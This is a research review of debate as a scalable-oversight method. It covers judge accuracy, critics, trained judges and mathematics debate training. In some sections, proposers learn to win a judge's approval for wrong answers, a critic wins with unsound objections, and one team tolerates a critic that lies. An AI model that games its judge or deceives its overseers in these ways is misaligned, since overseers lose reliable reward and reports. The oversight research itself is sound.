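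In another part of the study, a debater or consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges agreed with a consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. On tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, these effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same with a debate as with a consultant.

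### When persuasiveness stops helping

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether Khan's main finding held on the other tasks, ranking five debaters by how often each persuaded the judge. On the reading tasks, debates between more persuasive models gave more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller than Khan's. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy barely changed from one debater to the next.

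A later replication on grade-school mathematics found no positive relationship. It paired correct answers with 100 wrong ones, each with a written proof, and had seven models debate them in single speeches before four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy, and not consistently better than the judge alone.

The replication's rankings suggest that one reason may be judges' preference for arguments in a familiar style. Both judges from the Llama family ranked GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the group, as the least persuasive of the seven debaters. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with a larger model from its own family. If judges do prefer a familiar style, their rankings are a poor measure of how well the debaters reason.

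Kenton and colleagues looked for other reasons by reading 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The 12 TruthfulQA failures were more varied, but in six of them the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer chose a reading that supported its answer. A better judge would have avoided most of the logic failures, but the ambiguity in the TruthfulQA questions is a flaw in the task.

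Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters', which was better. They also thought judges had seen few debates in training, because developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly. They suggested fine-tuning models to judge debates.

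### Code and grid puzzles

By 2026, much stronger models could serve as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program can check answers to both the programming problems and the puzzles.

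In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant with an assigned answer, because the proposer always argues for an answer it believes. In a third condition, the judge sees only the problem and the solution.

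Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. F1 is calculated separately for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two:

- F1 = 2 × true verdicts ÷ (2 × true verdicts + false verdicts + missed cases)

For example, if 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60 percent. Its F1 for "correct" is 120 ÷ (120 + 40 + 0) = 0.75, but its F1 for "incorrect" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

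| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 |

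Three of the five judges did much better with a debate than with the solution alone. For the other two, any gain was too small for the experiment to detect. In the pairings where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. If the verdicts were used as rewards, such mistakes would teach a model to produce flawed work.

The first Qwen result depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included an instruction to be skeptical of the proposer's defence, which made the smaller judge reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate.

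As in the earlier experiments, rebuttals made almost no difference. In 94 to 99 percent of cases in the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after seeing only the solution and the critic's first message as it did after a full debate. Adding a second consultant with its own solution made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

### A tree that cannot exist

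*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one programming problem that shows how a critic can help. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and has to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes in it, including the node itself.

For some values of s, no such tree exists. The sum is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size 1, so the smallest possible sum is:

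- n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, so it accepted some impossible ones. With no critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, listed its checks in a table and approved the program, though none of the checks tested the faulty rule.

The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave an input on which the program fails, such as n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should reject this input, but it continues because 3 is not less than 3. The judge derived the minimum itself, traced the example and rejected the program. The judge could do this even if it could not have found the error unaided.

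The same post describes a failure with gpt-oss. The proposer's program worked for every n from 1 up but gave a wrong result for n = 0, as the critic pointed out. The judge again wrote a table of checks, but in the row for n = 0 it described a special case that was not in the code. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

### What the critic and the judge each need

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions are both met. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them as testimony.

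Debate can fail even when the critic is better at checking solutions than at producing them. Every model used as a critic was better at checking, including those in the two pairings where debate failed. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, or better by less than a point, so it had almost nothing to add. A judge who relies on the critic can't be expected to do much better than the critic does, and in the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own.

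Elasky and colleagues measured the second condition by reviewing samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, 91 to 100 percent of those verdicts after a debate included such checks. The share fell from 82 percent under consultancy to 31 percent under debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67 to 53 percent for Qwen3-4B. These two judges apparently checked less once someone else had offered an opinion.

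The evidence for the two conditions is thin. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether the failure of one condition alone would spoil a debate. Even the judges that checked may have depended heavily on the critic. In their June 2026 rewrite of the post, Elasky and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall on code was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this difference probably arises because the questions the critic gets wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues thought that much of what the judges did was "likely just rubber stamping".

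A commenter on the post objected that this was hardly debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer and nobody has to defend a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues accepted this point. When the commenter also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate over consultancy, they replied that plain accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the puzzles and 7.6 on code. The benefit therefore seems real, but it is evidence about independent criticism more than about the skill of winning an argument, which self-play rewards.

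### Why mathematics gives a weaker result

The June rewrite added three pairings on olympiad-level mathematics. Counting these, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings, but it beat a judge who saw only the solution in just one of the three mathematics pairings. With gpt-oss, debate scored 74.6, consultancy 68.2 and the solution alone 75.0, so debate only avoided the harm done by the consultant's speeches. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, scored 57.5 with a debate and 62.5 without any speeches. The exception was the larger Qwen pairing, which scored 69.0 with debate, 64.1 with the solution alone and 53.5 with consultancy.

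In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues noticed that models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps. The same thing happened on olympiad problems released only a few months earlier, which counts against their suspicion that the models had memorized the answers. A critic can therefore be right about a bad step even though the answer the judge has to mark is correct. In the tree problem, by contrast, a single failing input proves that the program is wrong.

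### The task or the judge

Debate has worked most reliably when the judge could not read the text. In the 2024 results from Kenton and colleagues, the same judges did well with debates about hidden articles and gained little or nothing from debate on other tasks. The type of task could explain this mixed record, but so could Elasky's two conditions, because a hidden article comes close to guaranteeing both. The debaters know something that the judge does not, and a program has already done part of the checking by verifying the quotations.

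The type of task can't fully explain the results, because on code alone one judge gained a great deal from debate and two gained nothing. The earlier judges may have been too weak. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that judges did better in TruthfulQA debates as their general capability rose. But a stronger judge would also do better without debate, so this finding doesn't show that stronger judges gain more from debate.

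When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. Without the critic's help, the stronger judge could find most of the errors that the critic had been pointing out.

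A judge's ability to solve the problem does not determine whether it is strong enough to benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the ARC puzzles by itself and still gained 14 points from debate, while the gpt-oss judge solved 59 percent of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

Debate seems to help judges who can check an objection but would not have found it themselves. The 2024 results fit this pattern fairly well. Gemma 7B could not use the debates, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not need them, and GPT-3.5, which is between the two in strength, gained a little. Judge strength is therefore part of the explanation, but stronger judges would not make debate more useful unless the debaters also improved.

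The gap between debater and judge doesn't by itself determine whether debate helps either. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, that gap was greatest for people and for small open models, yet people gained far more from debate than most of the models did. The benefit for people also depended on hearing both sides. Those who questioned a single consultant did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent correct.

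The debate format may partly explain the failures. Most of these debates were free-form, meaning each side could argue however it liked. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a cooperative format on expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. After a standard debate, the judge was correct 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing. Accuracy rose to 62.1 percent with the cooperative format, in which the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their minds. The advantage was clearest when the judge was much weaker than the models.

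So the strong models had useful knowledge that the judge could not extract from a debate between them. But when the two models come to agree, the judge has little left to decide. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

### Checking a new task first

Before anyone uses debate on a new kind of task, Elasky and colleagues advise a small trial:

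1. Collect a small set of examples from the new task with known answers.
2. Have the critic mark each solution as correct or incorrect, and have the judge do the same with no critic. Compare their scores.
3. Run some short debates and read the judge's explanations, to see whether it tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.

More rounds of debate are not expected to help if the critic is no better than the judge or if the judge does not check.

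The same trial would be useful before a transfer experiment. If a debater trained on stories does not improve the judge's verdicts when it debates about code, its skill may have failed to transfer, or the judge may have ignored a correct objection, as gpt-oss-20B did. Testing the untrained debater with the same judge would help distinguish these cases.

A null result with untrained debaters does not rule out a benefit from trained ones, since training could produce a better critic or objections that are easier to check. The hints on this point conflict. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly discouraging results from an earlier set of debates on code and reasoning. On ARC puzzles, however, choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than it helped consultancy, which they took as a tentative sign that training might help. When Kenton and colleagues chose the best of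 four speeches in 2024, the debaters appeared to become more persuasive, but the judges became no more accurate.

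## Judges trained on debates, and how they do on new questions and new debaters

Most of the judges described so far had not been trained to judge, which is why Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers fine-tune models for the job. The obvious way is to train a judge to predict which side is right, using many debates labeled with the correct answers.

A judge trained on debates can become more accurate by learning to weigh arguments. For instance, it may learn to check claims before accepting them, which Elasky and colleagues found judges did more often when debate helped them. It can also learn facts about the subject, so that it needs the debate less, or the habits of particular debaters, such as being vague when defending a wrong answer. Training encourages all three, since each makes the judge's answers more accurate.

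Only a judge's skill at weighing arguments should transfer to a new subject with new debaters. Knowing chemistry doesn't help it judge a debate about law, and the vagueness that gives a debater away may disappear once the debater is trained to win. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, warned that training models to be helpful and harmless may make them argue poorly for answers they would otherwise reject. A judge that had learned to spot half-hearted speeches would do well with such debaters but badly with others.

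### Practice with and without the speeches

The judge in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* trained on QuALITY debates with the correct answers, and a blind judge trained on the same questions without the speeches. Radhakrishnan tested both on held-out questions at three points in training.

| Training step | Judge with speeches | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
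| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The judge that read the speeches must have learned something from them, because the blind judge didn't improve. The blind judge could also have learned any giveaway in QuALITY's correct options, such as greater length, and it would have improved if practice on the questions and answers had taught the judges useful facts. By the formula given earlier, debate's own gain was 4.6 − (−0.2) = 4.8 points. Better debaters can't explain the rise, because the figures for all three versions of the judge cover the same debaters.

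Comparison with the blind judge doesn't rule out two other explanations. Radhakrishnan chose the test questions at random, and QuALITY has several questions about each story, so the judge had probably read quotations from some of the test stories during training, while the blind judge never saw any quotations. That exposure seems unlikely to account for the whole gain. The judge may also have learned the debaters' habits, since the test speeches came from versions of the model whose speeches it had trained on.

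### Judges that can see the whole problem

George and colleagues made a similar comparison without a hidden text, using MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option for each question. Two copies of GPT-4o then debated over three turns, one defending that option and the other defending the correct one.

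George and colleagues fine-tuned two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, on 500 complete debates with the correct answers. They also fine-tuned a blind version of each on the same 500 questions. The test used 1,000 other questions, and the judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

| What the judge read | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
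| No debate (blind judge) | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate between copies of the judge's own base model | 69.8% | 77.7% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| The same, with the best of four drafts for each speech | 75.2% | 79.8% |

Training the judge seems to have been necessary. When GPT-3.5 judged the debates without fine-tuning, it was less accurate than the fine-tuned blind judge, whichever model was debating. The weak results of Kenton's untrained judges in 2024 therefore seem less conclusive, at least for questions like these.

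It is less clear that the judges benefited from hearing two sides. GPT-4o mini gained 4.7 of its 6.3 points from debaters no stronger than itself. The debaters also had a private scratchpad to reason in before replying, and models often do better when they reason first. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from reading any written reasoning. George and colleagues compared the judges only with blind judges. A comparison with judges who read the speeches of a consultant, who argues for only one side, would have helped to settle this.

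### Debaters that the judge has not seen before

George and colleagues tried to keep a judge from relying on any one debater's habits by training it on several debaters, ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but this failed. They gave no figures, but they suspected the judge had learned to ignore the debates. This is plausible, because GPT-3.5's debates had barely helped the GPT-3.5 judge. If many of the training speeches contain little information about which answer is right, a judge can do about as well from the question alone. A mixture of debaters that differ in style but all argue well might work better.

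A GPT-3.5 judge trained only on GPT-4o's best-of-four debates was tested on other debaters. It was more accurate when the debaters were stronger, as supporters of debate would hope.

Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier human debates about QuALITY, objected in the comments that the judge's accuracy might have fallen only because the weaker models' debates were less like the ones it had trained on. It had trained on GPT-4o's debates, and GPT-3.5's would differ from those more than GPT-4o mini's would. Michael admitted that this did not easily explain why the debaters' Elo scores came out in the expected order, but found it odd that choosing the best of four drafts had not raised GPT-4o's score.

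The reply was that the Elo difference between GPT-4o with and without best-of-four was not statistically significant, and that the debaters' scores stayed about the same with an untrained judge. One could also train a separate judge on each debater's debates, so that every judge was familiar with the debater it was judging, and the graph would look roughly the same.

If that is right, it answers the objection and suggests that the judge's skill transfers to new debaters. A judge trained only on GPT-4o's debates would judge GPT-4o mini's debates about as well as one trained on them. But the reply included no numbers, and the new debaters were all weaker than the one used in training. A judge is more likely to need to handle stronger debaters, because debaters usually improve after its training ends.

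Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge on human verdicts instead of an answer key, using transcripts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They trained it partly because the untrained model was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, although only half of the consultants were right. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated.

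The speakers in those transcripts were people or GPT-4 Turbo. The judge had never trained on speeches by the much smaller model it later assessed. At first it was too skeptical. It sided with the new model in well under half of the consultancies, although the model was right in half of them. Arnesen and colleagues suspected that the new model either argued less well or sounded too different from the speakers the judge had trained on. A debate between two copies of one model would not reveal this skepticism, because the judge has to choose one of them.

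The judge's verdicts became more accurate as the new debater trained, so the new debater's arguments were still useful to the judge. This is the best evidence so far that a trained judge can cope with a new debater, including one that is learning to persuade it. But the questions were still about QuALITY stories.

The early skepticism also suggests a risk that, if a judge marks down unfamiliar speeches, a new model can earn more reward by imitating the style of the judge's training transcripts. This may partly explain why training made the consultants more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

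### What debates add to ordinary training

A judge trained on debates with correct answers also practices the underlying task. Researchers outside scalable oversight have compared such judges with models trained directly on the task.

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to judge debates about claims that fact-checking organizations had investigated. The judge had to decide whether each claim was supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. It was trained on 3,068 claims and tested on 500 others.

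| Evidence available | Untrained judge, with debate | Model trained without debates | Judge trained on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by human fact-checkers | 68.6% | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| Retrieved automatically | 53.4% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| None | 46.0% | 57.6% | 65.0% |

With the fact-checkers' evidence, the judge improved by 14.8 points but ended only 3 points ahead of the model trained without debates. It improved even more when the debaters had no evidence to cite, so it must have learned much about the claims and the four labels. For example, when working from retrieved evidence, the untrained judge labeled the evidence as conflicting for 26.2 percent of the claims to which that label did not apply. Training cut this to 1.5 percent. Knowing when to use a label helps on this dataset but may not help elsewhere.

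Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, trained a judge to decide whether online videos were scams, after a prosecutor and a defender had argued about each one. They wanted the judge to practise on the kind of debate it would meet later, so they split the training videos in half, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the half it had not trained on. Otherwise, the judge would have learned from debaters that had already seen example arguments about the same videos.

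On 1,324 new videos, a version of the model trained without debates was right 92.7 percent of the time. The judge trained on debates was right 93.4 percent of the time, a difference of about nine videos. It still reached 93.3 percent without a debate to read at test time, so almost all of this small gain came from getting better at classifying videos rather than from reading the debate.

The debates helped more with harmless videos that resembled scams, such as a real gift-card giveaway. The model trained without debates wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of these videos. The debate-trained judge wrongly flagged 6.1 percent without a debate and 4.4 percent with one.

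Wang and colleagues also gave the models misleading arguments built from real details of the videos. One such argument overturned 12.9 percent of the correct verdicts from the model trained without debates, but only 2.2 percent of the judge's. This test comes closer to measuring skill at weighing arguments. But GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments, and the judge had trained on GPT-5.5's arguments about other videos, so the judge may have learned to recognize that model's way of misleading.

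### Using debates to train a weak supervisor

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a trained judge as a teacher. In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels, in the hope that the larger model will surpass its teacher. Lang and colleagues added debates as follows:

1. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debate whether an answer is correct.
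2. A 7-billion-parameter model trains on the questions, the debates and the correct answers.
3. The smaller model labels a new set of questions from the same dataset.
4. The 14-billion-parameter model trains on those labels.

They trained and tested separately on each of four datasets. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about passages, CosmosQA has questions that need common sense, and AnthropicHH has people's preferences between AI responses. The table gives the larger model's final accuracy.

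| Source of the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained without debates | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| One small model trained with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Four small models, each with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

Lang and colleagues mainly report the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieved:

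- share recovered = (larger model's accuracy − small model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − small model's accuracy)

On SciQ, the small model trained without debates scored 90.0 percent, so the version with four sets of debates recovered (92.6 − 90.0) ÷ (93.4 − 90.0) = 76 percent of the gap. The version without debates recovered 44 percent. That 32-point difference in recovery is only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, because the whole gap is 3.4 points. The AnthropicHH result means little, since even the model trained on the correct answers did barely better than guessing.

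The gain was at most 0.2 points with a single debate per question. Averaging four small models that had read the same debates added almost nothing, so the variety of the debates seems to have mattered. The results are only indirect evidence about judging, because Lang and colleagues reported how well the larger model did but not how accurate the small model was after reading the debates.

### Whether a change of mind carries over to a related question

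Carro and colleagues tested whether what a judge learns from one debate carries over to another question, though they did not train their judges. They wrote ten pairs of claims on each of ten topics in science and technology, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. For this test, people read a debate about one pair and then chose between the claims in another pair on the same topic.

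One topic was supersonic flight. A debate might be about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research. The reader must then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone persuaded that supersonic airliners were already flying will probably choose the commercial flight.

People were right 50.6 percent of the time before the debate and 58.4 percent afterwards. The second figure is close to the 57.6 percent for questions about the debated claims themselves, and Carro and colleagues concluded that the benefit transfers.

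The evidence for this is weak. The result after the debate was not significantly better than chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 49 to 67 percent. The interval for the difference between the two kinds of question ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better. Because people answered different questions before and after the debate, the 7.9-point rise does not directly measure how many changed their minds.

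Even a clear gain would not have shown that people had become better judges. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to keep to a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, which largely answers the other questions on the topic. A reader who accepts that position could do better on those questions just by having learned a fact about aviation, and that fact would not help them judge a debate about synthetic embryos.

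Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to take this test. Its instructions included a true general belief in half of the runs and a false one in the other half, and its accuracy barely changed, from 51.8 to 51.0 percent. It was also instructed to change its view if the debate gave it good reason, so its instructions may have conflicted.

Differences in starting accuracy also complicate the wider comparison between people and models. Without assigned beliefs, the commercial models began at about 85 to 93 percent accuracy on the debated claims, probably because the facts were in their training data, which left little room for improvement. People began much lower. When Carro and colleagues lowered the models' starting accuracy by assigning beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 percent. Prior knowledge therefore explains part of the difference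 between people and models, but not why Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after reading debates.

### The shifts that the tests cover

The trained judges met new questions in every study, but new debaters in only two.

| Study | What the judge learned from | Debaters in the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Debates about QuALITY, with correct answers | Versions of the training debater |
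| George and colleagues | Debates about MMLU-Pro, with correct answers | The training debater and weaker models |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Human verdicts on debates and consultancies about QuALITY | A new, smaller model as it trained |
| He and colleagues | Debates about fact-checked claims, with correct verdicts | The same model as in training |
| Wang and colleagues | Debates about possible scam videos, with correct labels | A retrained version of the training debater |

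None of these studies trained a judge on one family of tasks and tested it on another. A brief search in December 2026 found no other study that did, but one may exist that uses different terms, since people who work on fact-checking or content moderation don't always call their systems debate judges.

Plans for using debate depend on the judge's training transferring to new tasks, which has not been tested. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, assume that developers will fine-tune the judge on a small set of debates that people have judged. They say success on tasks that people can't judge would depend on "favourable generalisation". Kenton and colleagues did not train the judge in their 2026 mathematics experiments, so their results can't show whether a judge's training would transfer.

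The frozen-judge experiment that Radhakrishnan proposed in 2023 would test this, but a smaller version would also be informative. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and 500 debates were enough to train a useful judge. Researchers could train one judge on debates about law and history and a blind judge on the same questions without the debates, then test both on chemistry and mathematics. If the judge that reads debates keeps its lead, it has probably learned something about weighing arguments. Testing with a different debater would also show how much of the lead depends on the first debater's habits.

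## Debate training in mathematics and its gains on held-out problems

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether a debate leads the judge to the right verdict. In 2026 some researchers began to measure whether debate training improves the proposer's answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why in a post about their study. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate, so after training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critique and any replies. On this view, the proposer's accuracy on new problems is the result that matters, and a better judge is useful only if it improves that accuracy.

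This also changes what counts as good behaviour by the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side as strongly as possible. They would accept a critic that sometimes lies, as long as the proposer learns to write correct solutions.

### How the proposer and the critic trained

Kenton and colleagues used problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on a random half of the problems and kept the other half for validation. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the validation problems. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

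Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is the rest, so the two always sum to one.

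To credit the right turn, the training program picks one turn at random, generates the debate up to that point once, and then generates several versions of the turn. It continues the debate from each version to a verdict and updates the weights only from the chosen turn. About half of each batch therefore trains the model to solve problems, and the other half to criticize.

These rewards did not use the answer key. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with verifiable-reward training and with judge-only training, in which the same judge votes on the solution without a critic.

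One of their transcripts shows a critique that worked. The proposer had to find the smallest possible value of E × F, where x, y and z are positive numbers and

- E = x/y + y/z + z/x
- F = y/x + z/y + x/z
- E + F = 8

The product equals E(8 − E), so the proposer looked for the smallest possible E. The three fractions in E are the roots of the cubic t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1, so this cubic must have three real roots. The proposer worked out that the cubic's slope can reach zero only if E is at least (√105 − 3)/2, or about 3.62, and took that as the minimum. The critic replied that at this value the cubic has just one real root, so no x, y and z can produce it. The judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. The proposer's condition was necessary but not sufficient, and its answer of about 15.86 was slightly below the true minimum of 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

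### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 1 | 77.3% |

Like Lang and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues report the share of a gap recovered, in this case the gap between judge-only and verifiable-reward training:
- (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67, or about 45 percent

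The percentage sounds more impressive than the 2.1 points behind it but is less certain, because its denominator depends on a single run of verifiable-reward training. If that run's true peak were 75.85 percent, the lower end of its 95 percent interval, debate would have recovered about 66 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but they note that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

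Debate training raised the model's accuracy by at least 8 points in total, since the model began below 66.7 percent. Judge-only training produced most of that gain. By the measure introduced earlier, debate itself added 2.1 points on held-out problems.

After accuracy peaked under judge-only training, it fell again while the reward kept rising, whereas under debate it stayed near its highest level for the rest of training. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than debate's higher peak, because someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. Debate took longer to reach its peak because they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer.

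Other ways of helping the judge did worse than judge-only training. When the judge saw two of the proposer's solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge sooner. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly. In the reading experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, most of the benefit came from showing the judge a case for each answer. In mathematics, showing the judge a second solution from the same model apparently didn't help as much as showing it an objection to the first.

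### How the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It compares the judge's verdicts with the key, using four counts:

- TP = correct answers that the judge approves
- FN = correct answers that it rejects
- FP = wrong answers that it approves
- TN = wrong answers that it rejects
- correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

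A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The score falls if a judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. The judges in this table are invented, and each grades 100 answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 80% | 0.52 |
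| Lenient | 70 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 75% | 0.35 |
| Harsh | 30 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 58% | 0.36 |

The lenient judge approves nearly everything, yet its accuracy is only 5 points below the balanced judge's. The correlation shows this leniency much more clearly. In judge-only training, the correlation fell steadily as the proposer learned to win approval for wrong answers, while under debate it stayed stable for much longer.

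Still, two judges with about the same correlation can provide very different training signals. The lenient judge approves 100 percent of correct answers and 83 percent of wrong ones, a difference of 17 points. The harsh judge approves 43 percent of correct answers and 7 percent of wrong ones, a difference of 36 points. Although the harsh judge is wrong more often, it gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be correct.

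### Better answers from a judge that gets worse

Wells and colleagues saw something like the harsh judge in their 2026 experiments. They trained Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic spoke once in one version of the debate, while in the other the proposer replied and the critic then spoke a final time.

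The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, final accuracy for both kinds of debate fell between that of judge-only training and verifiable-reward training, as in Google DeepMind's results. In the longer debates, the proposer kept improving even though the judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to win with harsh and unsound objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

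Training can favour correct solutions even when the judge rejects most of them, because it compares several debates about the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each proposer's reward. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the judge approves 43 percent of the correct ones and 7 percent of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.25, so correct solutions score on average 0.18 above it and wrong ones 0.18 below it. Elasky and colleagues make the related point that rejecting a correct answer does less harm than approving a wrong one, because it only withholds a reward. However, a judge that rejects every solution gives the proposer nothing to learn from.

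Wells and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of the improvement. They showed one run of each setup and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

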